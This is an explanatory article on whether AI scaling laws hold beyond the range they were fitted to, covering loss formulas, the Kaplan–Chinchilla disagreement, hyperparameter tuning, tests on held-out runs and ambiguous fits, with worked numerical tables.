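# Do AI scaling laws and capability trends hold beyond the data they were fitted to?

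## What is a scaling law, and what counts as a new regime?

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results, and extend the curve to predict how a much larger model would perform. This prediction is an extrapolation because it goes beyond the sizes anyone has measured. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, which is why they depend on extrapolation. Forecasters depend on it because investors and governments have to make decisions about models that don't exist yet.

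### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn the text into those probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. In pre-training, the first stage of training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous body of text. The number of training tokens measures how much text the model processes during pre-training.

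Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Running a token forward through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as many operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so researchers commonly estimate compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

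Loss is the average error of a model's predictions on held-out text, which is text not used in training. For each token, the researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these numbers, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0. A loss of 3.00 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5% (as a geometric average).

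### The two standard formulas

The simplest scaling law has one variable:

L = E + A·x^(-a)

L is the loss and x is the amount of one resource (parameters, tokens or compute). E is the floor, the loss that remains however large x becomes. The coefficient A is the loss above the floor at x = 1. The exponent a sets how fast the loss above the floor shrinks as x grows. A tenfold increase in x multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(-a) (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*).

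In the made-up curve L = 1.80 + 1.20·x^(-0.15), L is the loss and x is compute relative to the smallest run. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above the 1.80 floor by 10^(-0.15), or about 0.71.

| Compute relative to the smallest run (x) | Loss above the floor | Loss (L) | Average probability on the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.200 | 3.000 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.426 | 2.226 | 10.8% |
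| 1,000,000 | 0.151 | 1.951 | 14.2% |

Under a scaling law of this kind, returns to compute diminish in a very regular way. The first thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.774, and the next lowers it by 0.275. Halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes about a hundred times as much compute from any point on the curve.

Researchers usually plot these curves with both axes logarithmic, because a pure power law is then a straight line. The loss above the floor follows such a line, but adding the floor makes the total loss bend. Someone who ignored the floor and drew a straight line through the first two rows of the table would forecast a loss of 1.65 at x = 1,000,000, which is below the floor and therefore impossible on this curve. Ignoring the floor also changes fits to real data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a refit of six models from Pythia,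 a public series of language models, in which the fitted exponent differed by nearly a factor of two depending on whether the fit included a floor.

Nobody measures the floor directly; it comes out of the fit like the other two numbers. Its meaning also depends on what the experimenter held fixed. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained translation models of one fixed size on more and more data, and there the constant is the error left once a model of that size has run out of capacity. A bigger model would have a lower one. To separate the two effects one needs a law with two variables, the form that Hoffmann and colleagues made standard:

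L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the loss due to the model being finite in size, and B/D^b is the loss due to its having trained on a finite amount of text. E is what would remain with both unlimited, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text, the part of the next word that no reader could predict. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. (*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes parts of this fit, so the numbers are best taken as an illustration.)

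With those values, the model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens has a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54, or about 2.58. With unlimited text, a model of the same size would only reach 2.04. A researcher who varied only the data would report 2.04 as the floor.

The one-variable law for compute follows from the two-variable law if the developer picks the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for every compute budget. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) shows that the floor then stays the same and the new exponent is ab/(a + b). With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the new exponent is 0.154, close to the one in the example curve. Many researchers skip the algebra and fit the curve to the best run they have at each level of compute. Either way, a compute law assumes that developers keep choosing the split well at every scale.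 According to *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), the leading laboratories rely almost entirely on compute laws, usually with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters.

Because the two-variable formula adds its two terms, it treats the benefit of doubling the data as the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau and colleagues tested this on a grid of 404 training runs and found that it is not quite true, since increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The additive formula fit well in the middle of the grid but was off by several percent in the corners, where a model had far too much or far too little text for its size. They correct the formula by raising A/N^a + B/D^b to a fitted power before adding the floor.

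### Three things that people extrapolate

People use the phrase "scaling law" loosely for three kinds of fitted regularity, and the evidence behind them differs a great deal.

One kind of scaling law describes the loss within a single recipe. A recipe is everything that the researcher holds fixed or scales by rule from run to run: the architecture, the data mixture, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and its settings. A series of runs of increasing size with one recipe is called a scaling ladder, and it is a controlled experiment because the researcher decides what varies. In an early study, Hestness and colleagues shuffled a training set and cut it into subsets from 0.1% upwards, each about twice the size of the last. For each subset they searched for the model size that did best, scoring every model on the same validation set. They found power laws in translation,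 language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, with exponents that differed between fields. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) later reported power laws for language models in size, data and compute.

A few of the remaining settings still have to change with scale for the comparison to be fair. Videau and colleagues used a formula in N and D to set the learning rate (how large each adjustment of the parameters is) and the batch size. If they had kept both constant, some runs would have been poorly tuned, and the curve would have mixed the effect of poor tuning with the effect of scale.

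Another kind of regularity concerns scores on downstream tasks, which test abilities such as answering questions or writing code. Developers care more about these scores than about loss. The formulas can look the same as those for loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* applies both standard formulas to the negative logarithm of the share of problems that a model solves within a given number of attempts. If a developer collects the scores from the runs of a ladder, the training side is as well controlled as before. But the score also depends on which questions are in the test, how the tester words them and what counts as a correct answer, none of which is part of the recipe. Researchers observe the relation between loss and score after the fact and cannot set it directly.

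The third kind is a trend over calendar time. The forecaster plots a measure of ability against release date for successive models from various developers, then extends the line. One widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5 times a year, training datasets about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 2 to 6 times. No experimenter controls these inputs, and all three rise together, so the plot alone does not show how much each contributed. It therefore does not show how much progress would slow if money for compute ran short.

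So only the loss within one recipe rests entirely on a controlled experiment. The other two can still be useful, because a trend can hold for years without anyone knowing its causes. But when one of them fails, it is much harder to say why.

### Four ways of leaving the fitted range

The fitted range is the span of conditions that the data cover. A forecast can fall outside this range in four ways, and more than one can apply at once.

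The simplest kind of new regime is more scale with the same recipe. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a law to runs of between 10^18 and 10^20 operations, then used the same method to train one more model at 8 times the largest fitted compute, and its loss landed on the curve. Predictions do tend to be less accurate outside the fitted range. On a second grid, of 134 runs, Videau and colleagues found that the additive formula had an average error of 0.81% for held-out runs inside the fitted range, and 5.17% for three runs well beyond it in both model size and data. Their modified formula had an error of 0.70% on the same three runs, so much of the larger error came from the additive formula and not from the distance.

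A developer may also change the training recipe. A new architecture, data mixture or extra stage of training gives a different family of models, and Zhao and Ren note that a new data distribution or training protocol can change the floor as well as the exponent. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) reviewed over 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and concluded that the laws do not always hold for other architectures and training strategies. Recipes change often, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training (further training after pre-training) and to extra computation when the model is in use, neither of which is included in a scaling law for pre-training loss.

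The forecaster can also change the measure of performance, for example by using a curve for loss to predict exam results, or a curve for one benchmark to predict results on another. Commercial value is another such measure. The same report gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws.

Last, the conditions of use can change while the model and the nominal skill stay the same. Test designers pick tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, but real work involves incomplete information, limited resources and coordination with other people or AI agents. The report warns that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software.

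The claim that in three years a model with a thousand times the compute will do an accountant's job depends on trends holding through four changes: greater scale, almost certainly a new training recipe, a switch from loss or test scores to job performance, and a move from test conditions to a real office. A good fit to training loss is some evidence that trends will hold at greater scale, but hardly any evidence that they will hold through the other three changes.

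### When a new range is a new regime

A scaling law may still hold outside its fitted range if the forecast stays within the same regime, which is a range of conditions in which the same factors limit performance. Anyone can look up the fitted range, but the boundary of a regime depends on the models, and the data may contain no sign of it.

Under the two-variable law, limited size adds 0.35 to the loss of the model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and limited data adds 0.54. Multiplying the parameters by 100 without adding data cuts the size term to 0.07 and leaves the data term at 0.54. Another hundredfold increase in parameters would reduce the loss by only about 0.06 more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a model capacity-limited when it is too small for its data and data-limited when it has too little data for its size. Someone who extrapolated a steep curve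 from capacity-limited models into the data-limited regime would badly overstate the benefit of more parameters, even if nothing in the recipe had changed except model size.

Hestness and colleagues describe a similar sequence as training data grow. With very little data, a model does no better than the best blind guess, and the error curve is nearly flat. Error then falls as a power law until irreducible error dominates and the curve flattens again. A curve fitted only to the first region would predict almost no benefit from more data, while one fitted to the power-law region without an error floor would predict endless improvement.

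When scale increases and the recipe stays the same, a forecaster can at least state how far outside the data the forecast lies, such as 8 or 1,000 times the largest run. The other three departures can't be measured this way. For example, no multiple describes the distance from predicting the next word to working in an accountant's office. Each of these three can also introduce a limiting factor that was absent from every run in the fit, such as the quality of the feedback in post-training or the information that a client forgot to supply.

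## Do loss curves hold when the same recipe is made larger?

Researchers can test whether a loss curve holds by training a larger model with the same recipe and comparing its loss with the forecast. In most published tests, the forecast is within a few percent of the measured loss, and in the best it is within a fraction of a percent. The best-known failure came when researchers used fitted curves to choose the model size for a given amount of compute.

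### Forecasts made before the result

Early studies mostly described curves within the range of their data. Hestness and colleagues found power laws in four fields in 2017, although in translation the errors for their largest training sets drifted above the trend. They blamed harder optimisation and models running out of capacity. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, modelled the joint effect of model size and data in image classification and language modelling. He tested extrapolation by fitting only the smaller configurations and predicting the larger ones.

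OpenAI attempted a much longer extrapolation with GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code that was not in the training data. The team fitted a compute law with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the run started, without looking at any partial results, and the final loss landed very close to the curve. OpenAI published a graph of this but not the recipe, the coefficients or the amounts of compute, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. (The report also forecasts coding scores, which requires a further step from loss to ability.)

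Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has made forecasts that are easier to check. Its *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one member of the Delphi suite, describes a series of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 operations. Before the largest run, which had 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, the team registered a forecast of its final loss. Making the forecast took 300 times less compute than the run itself, and it was within 0.2% of the result.

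The project has also tried this with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, trained with 10^23 operations. The run reportedly finished with a lower loss, which is a better result for the model but still an error in the forecast.

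A later Marin run shows a larger error. *Meta Models* (2026) scores forecasts that its researchers froze on 25 August 2026, when the run was less than 4% complete. Marin's official law assumes a loss floor of 1.5 and fits a power law to the smaller runs at each stage of training. Its average error over the next 14 evaluations was 0.058, or about 2.6% of the last measured loss. The paper's own method, a pretrained statistical model, had an average error of 0.022, but it had also seen the large run's first five evaluations. A similar model given only the smaller runs had an error of 0.079, worse than the official law's. The run was then marked as crashed in the public log, with the last scored evaluation at 14.6% of training, so the forecasts of its final loss remain untested.

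The same ladder can also give a good forecast for one kind of text and a poor one for another. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) used the Delphi models to predict loss on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The fitted relation between compute and loss became inaccurate when enough of the larger models were left out. Even for loss on the training mixture, several fits may match the data about equally well, a problem that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines on Delphi and three other ladders.

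### What a 1% error is worth

A small percentage error in predicted loss can be a much larger percentage of the loss that scale can remove, because most of the loss is a floor that remains at any scale. With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens has a loss of about 2.02, of which 1.69 is the floor and 0.33 is removable. A 1% error in the total is about 0.02, or about 6% of the removable part.

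The same fit gives a compute exponent of about 0.154, which can be used to calculate how much extra compute would lower the loss by the size of a given error. Lowering the loss by 0.2% takes about 8% more compute, lowering it by 1% takes about 50% more, and lowering it by 3.5% takes nearly five times as much. These numbers would differ for another recipe, but they give a sense of scale for the errors below. If a forecast is 3% too low, a developer could need several times the planned compute to reach the predicted loss.

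### Tests on withheld runs

Very few groups can train a new 10^23-operation model to check a formula, so researchers more often take a grid of finished runs, withhold the ones that used the most compute, and fit the formula to the rest. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) does this with five published grids of language models, and in a second test withholds the runs with the most data instead.

Videau and colleagues designed a test that resembles what laboratories do. They sorted the runs of their 404-run grid into 14 groups by the ratio of training tokens to parameters, and withheld the 8 runs with the most compute in each group, 112 in all. They fitted each formula once to the remaining runs from all groups. For comparison, they also fitted a separate compute law within each group. The table gives the average error on the withheld runs.

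| Formula | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 tokens per parameter | 56–158 tokens per parameter | All groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive law (the Chinchilla form) | 1.52% | 3.47% | 1.94% | 2.34% |
| Coupled law (Skaling) | 0.45% | 0.88% | 0.42% | 0.60% |
| Farseer law, with nine fitted parameters | 0.46% | 1.20% | 0.73% | 0.80% |
| Separate compute law for each ratio | 1.32% | 0.77% | 0.86% | 0.99% |

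The additive law did worst between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, the range where developers who follow the usual advice train their models. It had fitted the middle of the grid well when the fit included runs on every side, but here it was fitted only to low-compute runs. The separate compute law did slightly better than the coupled law in this range. So laboratories' practice of fixing the ratio of tokens to parameters and extrapolating in compute alone seems reasonable, as long as they have some other way of choosing the ratio.

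A good fit to the runs inside the grid was a poor guide to accuracy at its edges. The additive law explained over 99% of the variation in loss among the interior runs of both of Videau and colleagues' grids, yet its errors at the edges were usually several times those of the coupled law. The Farseer law's extra parameters did not fix this. Videau and colleagues suggest that accuracy at the edges depends on whether the formula curves in the right way as model size and data grow together.

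How much the coupled law helps depends on the data. On seven runs with up to 25 billion parameters, far outside the 404-run grid, its average error was 2.31%, barely better than the additive law's 2.46%. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the two laws were about equally accurate because the fitted coupling was weak. Videau and colleagues proposed the coupled law, so independent tests are stronger evidence. *ArchSpace* (2026) provides some support, since a coupled formula also fitted its two baseline ladders more closely than an additive one.

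Other tests suggest that the additive law's errors are systematic. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) found that a Chinchilla baseline predicted too high a loss at the largest withheld size in its data, about 1.07 billion parameters. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted the 221 Chinchilla models with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of the larger ones. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a surface that could curve on logarithmic axes.

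The same paper fitted power laws with and without a floor to five small models, then predicted the loss of the three largest models in a series that went up to 12 billion parameters. Without a floor, the predicted loss for the largest model was 0.50 too low. Adding a floor cut the average error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from about 22% to 5.9% for one version of the series and to 10.2% for another. Even with a floor, the errors were far larger than those for predicting loss on ordinary training text.

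A better formula can also reduce the compute needed for the fit. Videau and colleagues tried training only two strips of the grid: small models with varying amounts of data, and models of varying size with very little data. On the first grid, this took about a tenth of the compute. When they used these strips to predict the runs far outside each grid, the additive law's errors rose to 9.8% and 14.6%, while the coupled law's were 1.5% and 1.2%. With so few runs where both size and data are large, the predictions depend more on the formula's assumptions, so a wrong assumption leads to much larger errors.

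### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) each trained a range of transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and found smooth loss curves, which they used to work out how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, which leaves an exponent of 0.27 for tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.50.

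The disagreement grows with every increase in compute because the exponents apply to ratios. For example, a developer might start with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, then get 100 times the compute.

| | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens | Resulting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 29 times | 3.5 times | 29 billion parameters, 69 billion tokens |
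| Hoffmann and colleagues | 10 times | 10 times | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens |

By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the first model would have a loss of about 2.18 and the second about 2.13. This gap is only 2% of the loss, but closing it would take roughly twice the compute. Loss changes slowly near the best split, so small biases in the measurements can move the apparent optimum a long way. Two groups could therefore both measure loss well and still disagree about the split.

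Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than the earlier Gopher model, which used about as much compute but had four times the parameters and far less training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) say in *Small-Scale Experiments* that developers who followed the older advice trained several early large language models on too little text.

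Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that two of their laws could not both hold forever. Under their compute law, the loss falls as C^(-0.050), where C is compute, if the developer always chooses the best model size. The number of training tokens this requires grows only as about C^0.26. Under their data law, even a very large model trained on D tokens can reduce the loss no faster than D^(-0.095). If D grows as C^0.26, the loss can fall only as about C^(-0.025). That exponent is half the compute law's, so at some point the compute law must predict a lower loss than the data law allows.

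They estimated that the two curves would cross at around 10^24 operations, with about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, but warned that these values were highly uncertain. At least one of the laws had to break down by that point. Since neither law included a nonzero minimum loss, they conjectured that the loss at the crossing might be a rough estimate of the entropy of natural language. They found the contradiction by combining fits they already had, without training a larger model.

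### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, but Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for runs of different lengths, which made the shorter runs look worse than they should have. Two studies in 2024 found other causes that mattered more.

Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the vocabulary layers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and turn the model's final numbers back into a probability for every token. These layers hold a small share of a large model's parameters but can hold nearly all of a small model's. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study using small models and Kaplan's way of counting,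 they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

The model dimensions that Lourie and colleagues report illustrate this. In their smallest model, the output layer accounts for 3.2 million of 3.5 million parameters, and in their largest, for 52 million of 270 million. The largest model is 78 times the size of the smallest with the output layer counted, and about 940 times without it. If the best numbers of parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, the true exponent for parameters is 0.50. A researcher who left the output layer out of both the parameter count and the compute would instead find an exponent of about 0.61, with no sign of a problem in the fit.

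In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the Kaplan result on two datasets, then corrected three causes of its discrepancy with Hoffmann's. The first was again the final layer, whose computation Kaplan and colleagues had left out. The second was the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, which had been too long for small models. The third was the optimiser's settings, which need to change with scale. With all three corrected, the result was very close to Hoffmann's. They also found that learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected as the cause, was not essential.

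All of these causes affect small models more than large ones, so they distort the fitted exponent, and extrapolation carries that error to larger scales. An error that raised every loss by the same proportion would have left the exponent unchanged. The problem in this case was already present in the smallest runs, and did not come from a new limit at larger scale.

Researchers have not fully settled how best to split compute between parameters and tokens since then. Videau and colleagues found that on their first grid, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows under the coupled law but stays nearly constant under the additive law. Ten times beyond the data, the two laws recommend ratios that differ by a factor of about ten. On their second grid, the coupled law implies that the ratio rises. The familiar rule of about 20 tokens per parameter may therefore fit some recipes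 well and others poorly.

### How much tuning a small model needs

After the Kaplan episode, many researchers concluded that models with under 100 million parameters are too small to give reliable scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues argue that the problem is instead poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and batch size.

They trained models of seven sizes, each about twice as large as the last. They fitted the law to the four sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters, used the 67 million and 134 million sizes for validation while developing the method, and kept the 268 million size for the final test. The test models had 8 times as many parameters as the largest models in the fit. Training tokens grew at the same rate, so the test models took about 64 times as much compute to train.

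At each size, the researchers picked values for seven hyperparameters at random from wide ranges. The learning rate, for example, ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four sizes used in the fit, 128 at each validation size and 64 at the test size. This was feasible because small models take little compute. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

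They then refitted the law as if they had tried fewer combinations of settings at each size. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible, so someone who tried only a handful would have concluded that small models do not follow scaling laws. With 16, the poorly tuned runs still added too much noise for a reliable estimate. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated weakly. It predicted the larger models accurately only with 256.

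Other improvements made an already visible law more precise. Choosing the best hyperparameters separately for each combination of size and tokens halved the squared error on the test models, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut it by 98%. Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law from each. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's finding, since curves based on different counts can fit well and still imply different splits of compute.

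### Why tuning matters less as models grow

Good settings are rarer in small models. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings, and 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Bits per character is a version of loss that can be compared between tokenisers. A search of 4 random combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a setting that good for the small model, and a 73% chance for the larger one. With 16 combinations, the chances are 73% and over 99%.

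A brief search therefore tends to leave the small models with losses that are too high, while the larger models are close to their best. A curve fitted to these losses will usually be too steep and overestimate the gains from further scale.

Lourie and colleagues also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning how many independent directions in the space of settings have much effect on the loss near the best point. This number falls towards one as models grow, mostly because of the added parameters and much less because of added data. In a random search, the remaining error shrinks as M^(-2/g), where M is the number of combinations tried and g is the effective number of hyperparameters. Trying four times as many combinations therefore halves the error when g = 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth when g = 1.

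The paper does not fully explain why this happens. It tests models of how the effect of hyperparameters changes with scale, but none captures the finer details. It also warns that the pattern might change if the network were set up differently.

Even thorough tuning did not make distant forecasts reliable. Lourie and colleagues drew separate samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four smallest model sizes, and fitted a law to each sample. The laws agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes because their estimates of the loss floor varied widely. Small models' losses are so far above the floor that they provide very little information about it.

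Assumptions about the loss floor can reverse a practical conclusion. One experiment compared two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Putting them before each block worked better at every size where the laws were reliable. The other design would eventually do better at some untested size if each design had its own fitted floor, but never if they shared one. The researchers could not tell from the data which assumption was right, so they based their choice on the range they had measured and on which design was easier to tune.

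### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers can't afford to try 256 combinations of settings on a model that costs millions of dollars to train, so they need a rule for deriving good settings for a large model from good settings for a small one.

The best learning rate usually changes with model size. Each unit in a wider layer adds up more inputs, so an update at the same learning rate changes the layer's output more. A rate that works well in a narrow model may therefore make a wide one unstable. In 2021 Yang and colleagues introduced maximal update parametrisation, or muP, which adjusts each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to its width. It aims to keep the layer's outputs, and the changes in them, about the same size at any width. With Adam, a common optimiser, the learning rate of the inner layers is inversely proportional to width, so a model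 16 times as wide uses a sixteenth of the rate. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) explains that the best base learning rate then stays about the same across widths.

The Delphi recipe has a rule of this kind and also corrects for longer training, since training length grows as well as width. It multiplies the learning rate by (T0/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T0 is 2.5 billion. For the 600-billion-token run, this factor is about 0.19. The team therefore had a learning rate for the large model before training it, and their forecast covered a run whose settings followed the same rule as those of the small runs.

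An alternative is to fit scaling laws to the best hyperparameters, as Videau and colleagues did for their grids. *ArchSpace* includes the learning rate and batch size in its loss formula, and for one of its searches recommends starting from the predicted optimum and then choosing the final recipe by measured loss. Checking the measured loss seems sensible, because the predicted settings are extrapolations too. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, the predictor favored larger learning rates for larger models when data was scarce, but the paper suggests that this may only reflect a lack of variety in the predictor's training set.

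These rules keep uneven tuning from distorting the curve, though none of them predicts the loss of a larger model. *Scaling with Collapse*, for example, reports that when hyperparameters were scaled by a particular recipe, the loss curves of models of different sizes, plotted over the course of training, fell onto a single curve after a simple normalisation. A developer can then compare a large run with the expected shape long before it finishes.

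Lourie and colleagues suggest that so many transfer rules work reasonably well simply because large models are less sensitive to their settings. Filatov, Wang and colleagues write in *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* that no unifying principle yet explains transfer across both model size and data. In models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, they found that the best pair of learning rate and batch size always gave the output layer the same norm, a measure of how strongly it can amplify its input. But many worse pairs also gave that norm, so the norm alone cannot identify the best settings.

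A rule can also work for most of a run and then fail. When Marin scaled up its recipe from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, the data mixture and training schedule mostly carried over. But between about steps 70,000 and 80,000, the loss became unstable and the team had to change the recipe. A forecast based on the original recipe then no longer applied to the model.

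## Why do equally good fits give different forecasts, and how can a forecast be tested?

Several curves can usually fit the losses measured in a scaling ladder about equally well but still disagree about a much larger run. This is mainly because, over a limited range, a curve with a low floor and a small exponent looks almost the same as one with a high floor and a large exponent. Comparing how closely the curves fit therefore won't settle which one to trust. The most direct test is to check their predictions against runs larger than any used in the fit.

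### How the floor and the exponent trade off

The made-up curve L = 1.80 + 1.20·x^(-0.15), where x is compute relative to the smallest run, has a floor of 1.80. A rival curve, L = 1.50 + 1.50·x^(-0.105), has a lower floor of 1.50 and a smaller exponent.

| Compute (x) | Loss with floor 1.80 | Loss with floor 1.50 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.0% |
| 10 | 2.650 | 2.678 | +1.1% |
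| 100 | 2.401 | 2.425 | +1.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.226 | 2.226 | 0.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.101 | 2.070 | -1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.951 | 1.852 | -5.1% |

Between x = 1 and x = 1,000, the curves are never more than about 1.2% apart. At x = 1,000,000 they differ by 0.10 in loss, which corresponds to a large difference in compute. Reaching a loss of 1.85 takes about 1,500 times more compute on the 1.80 curve than on the 1.50 curve. A loss of 1.80 takes 4.5 million times the compute of the smallest run on the 1.50 curve, and the 1.80 curve never reaches it with any amount of compute.

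The curves are hard to tell apart because their slopes are nearly equal near the middle of the fitted range. For L = E + A·x^(-a), the loss falls at a rate of a·(L - E) for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of x. At x = 30, this rate is 0.15 × 0.72 = 0.108 on the 1.80 curve and 0.105 × 1.05 = 0.110 on the 1.50 curve. The data determine the slope fairly well, so they also determine the product of the exponent and the loss above the floor, but they constrain each factor separately much less.

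The two curves differ only in curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. This rate is a²·(L - E), which is about 0.016 on one curve and 0.012 on the other. Small errors in the measured losses can easily hide this difference. A slightly adjusted version of the other curve, L = 1.50 + 1.485·x^(-0.1066), stays within 0.7% of the 1.80 curve over the fitted range, and its forecast at x = 1,000,000 is even lower, at 1.84.

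This is why Lourie and colleagues got widely varying floors from repeated samples of small models. Fixing the floor in advance, as Marin did at 1.5 in its official law, makes the remaining estimates steadier, but the number that matters most for a distant forecast is then an assumption.

### Mapping all the fits that match

Researchers usually fit a scaling law by computer search. A program starts from guesses for the floor, coefficients and exponents, then adjusts them until no small change reduces the fitting error, the overall mismatch between the curve and the measured losses. It repeats this from many starting points and keeps the best result it finds. It may still miss the best fit, and it returns only one fit even when others are almost as good.

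Mlodozeniec and Frei, in *Ambiguous Fits*, use a method called branch and bound that can find the best fit to within a stated tolerance and prove it. For a law with one variable, it works like this:

1. Describe each curve by its floor, its loss above the floor at the smallest run, and the fraction of that loss that remains after a fixed increase in compute. Raising any of these numbers never lowers the predicted loss for any run in the ladder.
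2. Take a box of possible curves, meaning a range for each of the three numbers. The lowest corner of the box gives the lowest loss that any curve in it can predict for each run, and the highest corner gives the highest.
3. Compare the measured losses with these intervals. If a measured loss lies outside its interval, every curve in the box misses it by at least the distance to the interval. Combining these distances gives a minimum fitting error for the whole box.
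4. Discard the box if its minimum is no better than the best fit found so far. Otherwise cut it in half and repeat with each half.

The program stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than the tolerance. A variant of the search then finds the highest and lowest losses that near-optimal fits predict at a larger scale. The range between them is called a prediction envelope.

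Mlodozeniec and Frei demonstrate the problem with ten artificial measurements from a ten-thousandfold range of compute, with 2% noise. Two fits of the standard one-variable law had fitting errors within 0.12% of each other. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

They designed these data to be ambiguous, so the factor isn't typical. The underlying curve was two power laws joined end to end, with exponents of about 0.47 and 0.33 and no floor. At the target scale, the prediction envelope, which includes every fit whose error is within 1% of the lowest, spans losses from about 0.12 to 0.24. The curve that generated the data gives a loss of about 0.045 there, far below the envelope. The method correctly found the range of forecasts that the standard law allows, but the standard law was the wrong formula.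 A prediction envelope therefore doesn't cover uncertainty about which formula is right.

They also examined four published ladders:

| Ladder | Runs in the fit | Training compute (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 |
| Llama 3, from Meta | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 |
| DCLM, from Apple | 149 | 1.05 × 10^18 to 3.83 × 10^22 |
| Delphi, from Marin | 81 | 3.28 × 10^18 to 3.64 × 10^20 |

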